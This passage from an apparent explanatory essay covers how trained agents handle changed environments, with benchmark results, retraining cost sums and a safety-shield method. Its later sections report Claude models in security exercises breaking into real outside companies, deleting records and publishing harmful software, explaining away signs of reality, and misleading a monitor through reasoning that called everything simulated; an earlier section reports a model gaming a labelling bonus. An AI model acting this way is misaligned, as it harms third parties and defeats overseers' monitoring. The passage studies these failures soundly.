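The experiment with the small model comes closer to separating the two. Lv and colleagues broke a tool, left a spare that did the same job, and varied what the broken tool returned. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three tools they broke one at a time.

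| What the broken tool returned | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| A message that it was unavailable | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| The same message, naming the spare tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |

An explicit warning raised the reinforced model's score by about 5 points. Naming the spare tool raised it by another 21, nearly back to its ordinary score of 91.4, so the model could change its strategy when it knew what to change to. The imitation-trained model gained almost nothing from either message. It failed to revise its strategy even when the message named the spare tool.

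Neither explanation is enough for every agent. GPT-5.5 failed on about a quarter of the altered Endless Terminals tasks. It never recognised the change in 19.4% of attempts, but when it did, it nearly always found the cause and a way round it. Detection was therefore the larger problem for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in that study. Grok-4.20 missed the change equally often, but in far more attempts it recognised the change and then failed to find the cause. Neither explanation, as usually stated, covers this failure, which accounts for most of the difference between the two models.

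The study of hidden rules suggests that this remains difficult for newer models. GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 63.7% for correctly identifying what had changed, and the top four models overall ranked in the same order on this measure. An identical description before and after the change is harder to interpret, because the agent may have missed the drop in its payoffs or seen it and attributed it to something else. The two studies used very different tasks, so comparing their scores cannot show whether newer models adapt better than GPT-5.5.

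### Training on altered tasks

If agents adapt badly because they have rarely had to, practice on altered tasks should help. Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download and train. They trained it on 8,000 tasks from Endless Terminals, either all ordinary or half altered, and tested it on new tasks. The last column of the table is the altered score divided by the ordinary score.

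| Training | Ordinary tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| Reinforcement, ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20% |
| The same, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38% |
| Reinforcement, half the tasks altered | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49% |
| Reinforcement, both versions of each task | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49% |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59% |

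Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks improved the model's performance on them but left it just as vulnerable to change. Training on altered tasks more than doubled its success on new altered tasks and barely reduced its performance on ordinary ones. This is good evidence that broader training helps.

The third row gives some support to the case for world models. That model also learned to predict what the terminal would print after each command. It did nearly as well on altered tasks as the models that had practised on them, although it had never seen one before. The gap between its ordinary and altered scores stayed large in percentage points because its ordinary score rose too. The experiment does not show whether the model used its predictions to plan or simply learned more about terminals from learning to predict.

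In the last row, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding the labels only at test time raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with them raised it to 37.9%. The researchers then tried rewarding the behaviour of good adapters. One version gave a small bonus for trying a new fix after a failed command, provided the model had first labelled a step as diagnosing or revising. These labels soon followed 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The model could earn the bonus without diagnosing the problem correctly, because the bonus depended only on labels and patterns of commands.

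Training on altered tasks also helped less outside the collection that supplied them. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, training on both versions raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%. A larger model, with 14 billion weights instead of 8 billion, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals but only from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite. Both models did poorly on TB-Lite even without changes, which limited how much the training could help. The same program designed the changes for training and testing, so even the larger gains do not show how the models would handle a kind of change it never produces.

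Lv and colleagues found that different kinds of training examples fixed different failures. They altered 30% of the imitation examples so that some contained unexpected messages from tools, some had no solution, and some gave tools new names and descriptions. Training on all three kinds cut the loss of accuracy on the price tool with a new job from 50% to 4%, and the model correctly declined 99.6% of the impossible questions. With only the unexpected messages, the model handled errors that named a replacement tool well but declined just 1.7% of the impossible questions. With only the unsolvable examples, it declined 99.2% of them but still lost 37% of its accuracy when a tool had moved.

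## What this means for putting learned agents to work in changed worlds

A company that deploys a trained agent has to prepare for conditions that differ from those in training, and the four views lead to different advice.

If a learned agent only repeats what once worked, the company deploying it should restrict it to conditions like those in training. The company then has to turn down work outside those conditions, and it has to know which conditions matter. These may differ between agents, as the same forest clearings were a trap for buntings but apparently not for cardinals.

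If planning is the remedy, the company should pay for the extra computing time and keep the agent's world model accurate. Even then, the agent may miss a better option that a change has made available. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared PPO with two agents that learn world models, testing them in small grid worlds. When a different key began to open a door, both adapted sooner than PPO. When lava became safe to cross, one of the two, Dreamer, never found the shortcut this created.

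Broader training takes the most effort before release, because someone has to think of the variations and build them. Continual learning needs reliable feedback from the agent's daily work, and the agent keeps changing after it has been tested.

A company can combine several of these, for example by training an agent broadly, letting it plan and limiting what it may do. But the company still has to choose whether to freeze the agent's weights or keep updating them.

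### Freezing or updating

The main reason to freeze an agent is that engineers can test exactly what they release, although the results go out of date as the world changes. If the agent keeps learning, the results also go out of date as the agent changes. For example, if a full set of tests takes as long as 200 tasks and the agent updates after every task, it will have updated 200 times by the time the engineers get the results.

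In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) measured how much accuracy learners lost when they were frozen, using 3,933 simulated runs. The learners were simple classifiers that made predictions on a stream of data, and partway through the stream the correct answers changed. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the change, averaged over sudden, gradual and recurring changes.

| Data | Frozen | Retrained on a schedule | Updated after every example |
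|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Network intrusions | 28.7 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| Loan defaults | 48.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 |

Updating the models constantly worked so well that adding full retraining made no practical difference. But these models were linear, and they received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A deep network can lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning, and a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

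Dasari also tested two alarms that trigger retraining, one when errors pass a threshold and one when a statistical test detects a change. Each model could retrain only a limited number of times. After a sudden change in the artificial data, models on a fixed schedule got 70.3% right, compared with 61.8% and 61.4% for the two alarms. The error alarm tended to go off too early. When new versions took effect quickly, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings on random fluctuations before the change and had none left afterwards. The statistical test often missed gradual changes altogether. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule only when the old and new conditions kept alternating, and not by a statistically significant amount.

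Scheduled retraining is a compromise between freezing a policy and constantly updating it. Engineers can test each version before release and go back to the old one if it fails. But the old version stays in use while they prepare the new one. In one of Dasari's settings, preparation took 520 steps and the schedule called for a new version every 500, so the system skipped every second retraining.

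### What retraining is worth

At the fork, an agent that keeps turning left after room A has emptied loses 6 on every trip. Suppose a deployed agent also loses 6 per task after a change, and changes come every 1,000 tasks. If the agent is frozen and nobody monitors it, it loses 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 between changes. If the company notices after 50 tasks and retrains the agent at a cost of 1,000, the total cost is 50 × 6 + 1,000 = 1,300. Retraining would be worthwhile at any cost up to 6,000 − 300 = 5,700.

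More generally, retraining pays if

R < c(N − d)

where R is the cost of retraining, c is the loss per task, N is the number of tasks between changes, and d is the number of tasks before the corrected agent takes over. If changes came every 200 tasks, the right side would be 6 × 150 = 900, and retraining for 1,000 would lose money. False alarms matter too. With four unnecessary retrainings for every real change, the company would pay 5,300, which is still less than 6,000. A fifth would bring the total to 6,300, and it would do better to leave the agent alone.

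An agent that never stops learning looks even better by this measure, since the caching agent at the fork lost only 30 before it switched. But the sum doesn't include the resources needed for testing or the risk of a bad update, so it isn't enough to decide between retraining and continual learning.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, work with a more general version of the sum. They add up the costs of errors and retraining over T periods, and they count the risk of deploying a new model among the costs of retraining. They prove that the best schedule contains at most

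T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one further period of data can change the error rate. With ten periods and an L of 0.01, the limit drops below 1 once α exceeds 0.81. A company in that position should not retrain at all.

All these calculations assume that the company can see what the agent is losing. But a monitor that tracks losses will miss a better option that appears elsewhere, just as the agent does. Feedback may also arrive long after the decision.

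### When the feedback comes late

The property company Zillow lost heavily this way in 2021. Its Zillow Offers business forecast home prices, bought homes, and tried to resell them at a profit. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). At least 6,600 of the homes bought that quarter were therefore still unsold when it ended, and Zillow did not yet know what buyers would pay for them.

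In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Group reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for every home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Presumably it had already agreed to buy many of them, so it kept losing money after it recognised the mistake. According to Inman (2021), Zillow's Homes segment lost $422 million in the third quarter. Zillow closed the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

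Zillow's chief executive blamed the unpredictability of house prices, but the business would also have needed more capital than Zillow wanted to commit, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) notes that the company had blamed a labour shortage. The published losses do not separate forecasting errors from decisions about how many homes to buy. The case is good evidence of how much money a company can lose when feedback arrives late, but weaker evidence about learned models in particular.

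The sum's most serious omission is harm that nobody can undo. Zillow could at least sell the homes for less than it paid, but an agent might delete the only copy of someone's records. In the sum, the 50 tasks before detection would still cost 300. If one task in 10,000 caused a million in damage, those 50 tasks would cost another 5,000 on average. A company should not weigh some kinds of harm, such as a death, against retraining costs at all.

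### Adjustment speed as a safety constraint

To prevent such harm, an agent has to become more careful before it has made enough mistakes to learn from. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to do this in July. The idea is to treat a situation as unsafe if it is about to change faster than the agent can safely adapt. The method has four steps:

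1. One network summarises the agent's recent experience as a point in an abstract space, and another forecasts where that point will be a short time later. The distance between the two points, A, is the adaptation that the change will require.
2. The agent's capacity to adapt, C, comes from its training record. The method collects the changes after which the agent's rate of unsafe events returned to a tolerable level within a set time, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes.
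3. The ratio ρ = A/C compares the two. If it is above 1, the method lowers the highest risk that an action may carry from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ sets how strongly it reacts.
4. If the agent chooses an action above this limit, a "shield" replaces it with the least risky action available.

Suppose A is 3, C is 2, τ₀ is 0.40 and λ is 0.2. Then ρ is 1.5 and the limit drops to 0.30, so the shield would block an action with a predicted risk of 0.35, which it would normally allow. Only successful recoveries count towards C, though, so the agent may have failed to recover from some changes smaller than C.

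Tomashevskiy tested the method in a driving simulator in which a car merges with other traffic. The density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic kept switching, as did the noise in the car's observations. One version of the agent received a penalty for risky actions when ρ was above 1, one had the shield, and one had both. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps, averaged over ten runs.

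| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Penalty | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Shield | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Both | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The safety methods seem to help, but these figures only weakly support the theory behind them. Conditions switched with probability 0.5 at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 switches and could not show recovery from any one of them. The experiment did not include an ordinary shield that ignores ρ, which might have worked as well. The results also do not show whether the safer cars still merged successfully. In the second and third rows, the worst 1,000 steps in a row are safer than the average 1,000 steps after a switch. This is impossible, so some of the figures must be wrong or not measured as the paper describes.

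The definition is still useful because it makes a deployer compare the speed of change with the speed of recovery. But it depends on a forecast, so if room A empties overnight without warning, A will be close to zero and the agent will carry on as usual.

### Four incidents during security tests

A company may also give an agent false information about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which this happened to the company's own Claude models. In each security exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the internet open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions.

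Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to give up eight times, but the command to quit did not work, and it went on to enter someone else's machine.

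In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The September assessment is more critical. Researchers showed each result from Mythos 5's run, in isolation, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue.

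The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents after altering what the model had seen.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | signs that the system was real | said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | a plain statement that the system was real | never published the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
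| Research model | a statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | stopped in 100%, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | evidence that the company was real | acted in 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice that access was not permitted | acted in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | an operator's message forbidding access | acted in 0% |

Benchmarks of changed tasks distinguish failing to notice a change from failing to revise a strategy, and Mythos 5 did some of both. It usually explained away the evidence, and even when the evidence was strong enough for it to express doubt, it mostly carried on. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but treated access as something the organisers had arranged, so clearer permissions helped where better detection of reality would not have.

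Instructions also quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

### How newer models behave

To find out how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated exercises with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But newer models are not always safer, since Opus 4.7 is older than Mythos 5 and its rate was 22%.

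These rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful actions, and the newer models took them only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The replays of the real incidents avoid part of this problem, and the newer models also held back more often in most of those cases.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person under attack was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although it usually answered correctly when asked whether continuing would harm a real person. When the researchers also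 added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

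### Was it trained behaviour in a changed setting?

The incidents look like cases of a learned policy failing because its environment changed. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one during training would usually have been right. Anthropic suggests that its models may have become biased towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure. The same assumption does harm when a model is working on real systems.

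The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks whose intended solution was missing. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which we would not expect if training rewarded it. The explanation also does not fit Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real. Anthropic found no single root cause.

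The false prompt also matters, because a model that believes what its operator says about the internet isn't necessarily repeating an old habit. A planner at the fork would go wrong too if someone gave it a false map. The prompt explains how the incidents began better than why they continued, since Mythos 5 went on for more than a thousand actions after reaching the real internet.

A tendency to finish the task no matter what may be a better candidate for what the models carried over from training. The small model that invented distances when its tools broke had also never been rewarded for declining. As a remedy, Anthropic has tested training on impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks and one without, and released the one without because its staff found it more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake. In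 a later comparison, researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider set of these tasks averaged about 2.8. This is good evidence that broader training helps, but the comparison didn't vary the share of simulated environments, so it can't show whether those environments caused the bias.

The incidents weaken the main argument for freezing a model's weights. The weights did not change during the runs, yet testing before release had missed the problem because no test had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The incidents also show that monitoring can fail just when the agent is wrong about its situation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about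 1% when it could read the reasoning, which described everything as simulated.

One of the simplest and most effective changes was to give the internal research model a working command to end an impossible task and tell it that using the command would bring no penalty. With this change, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone.
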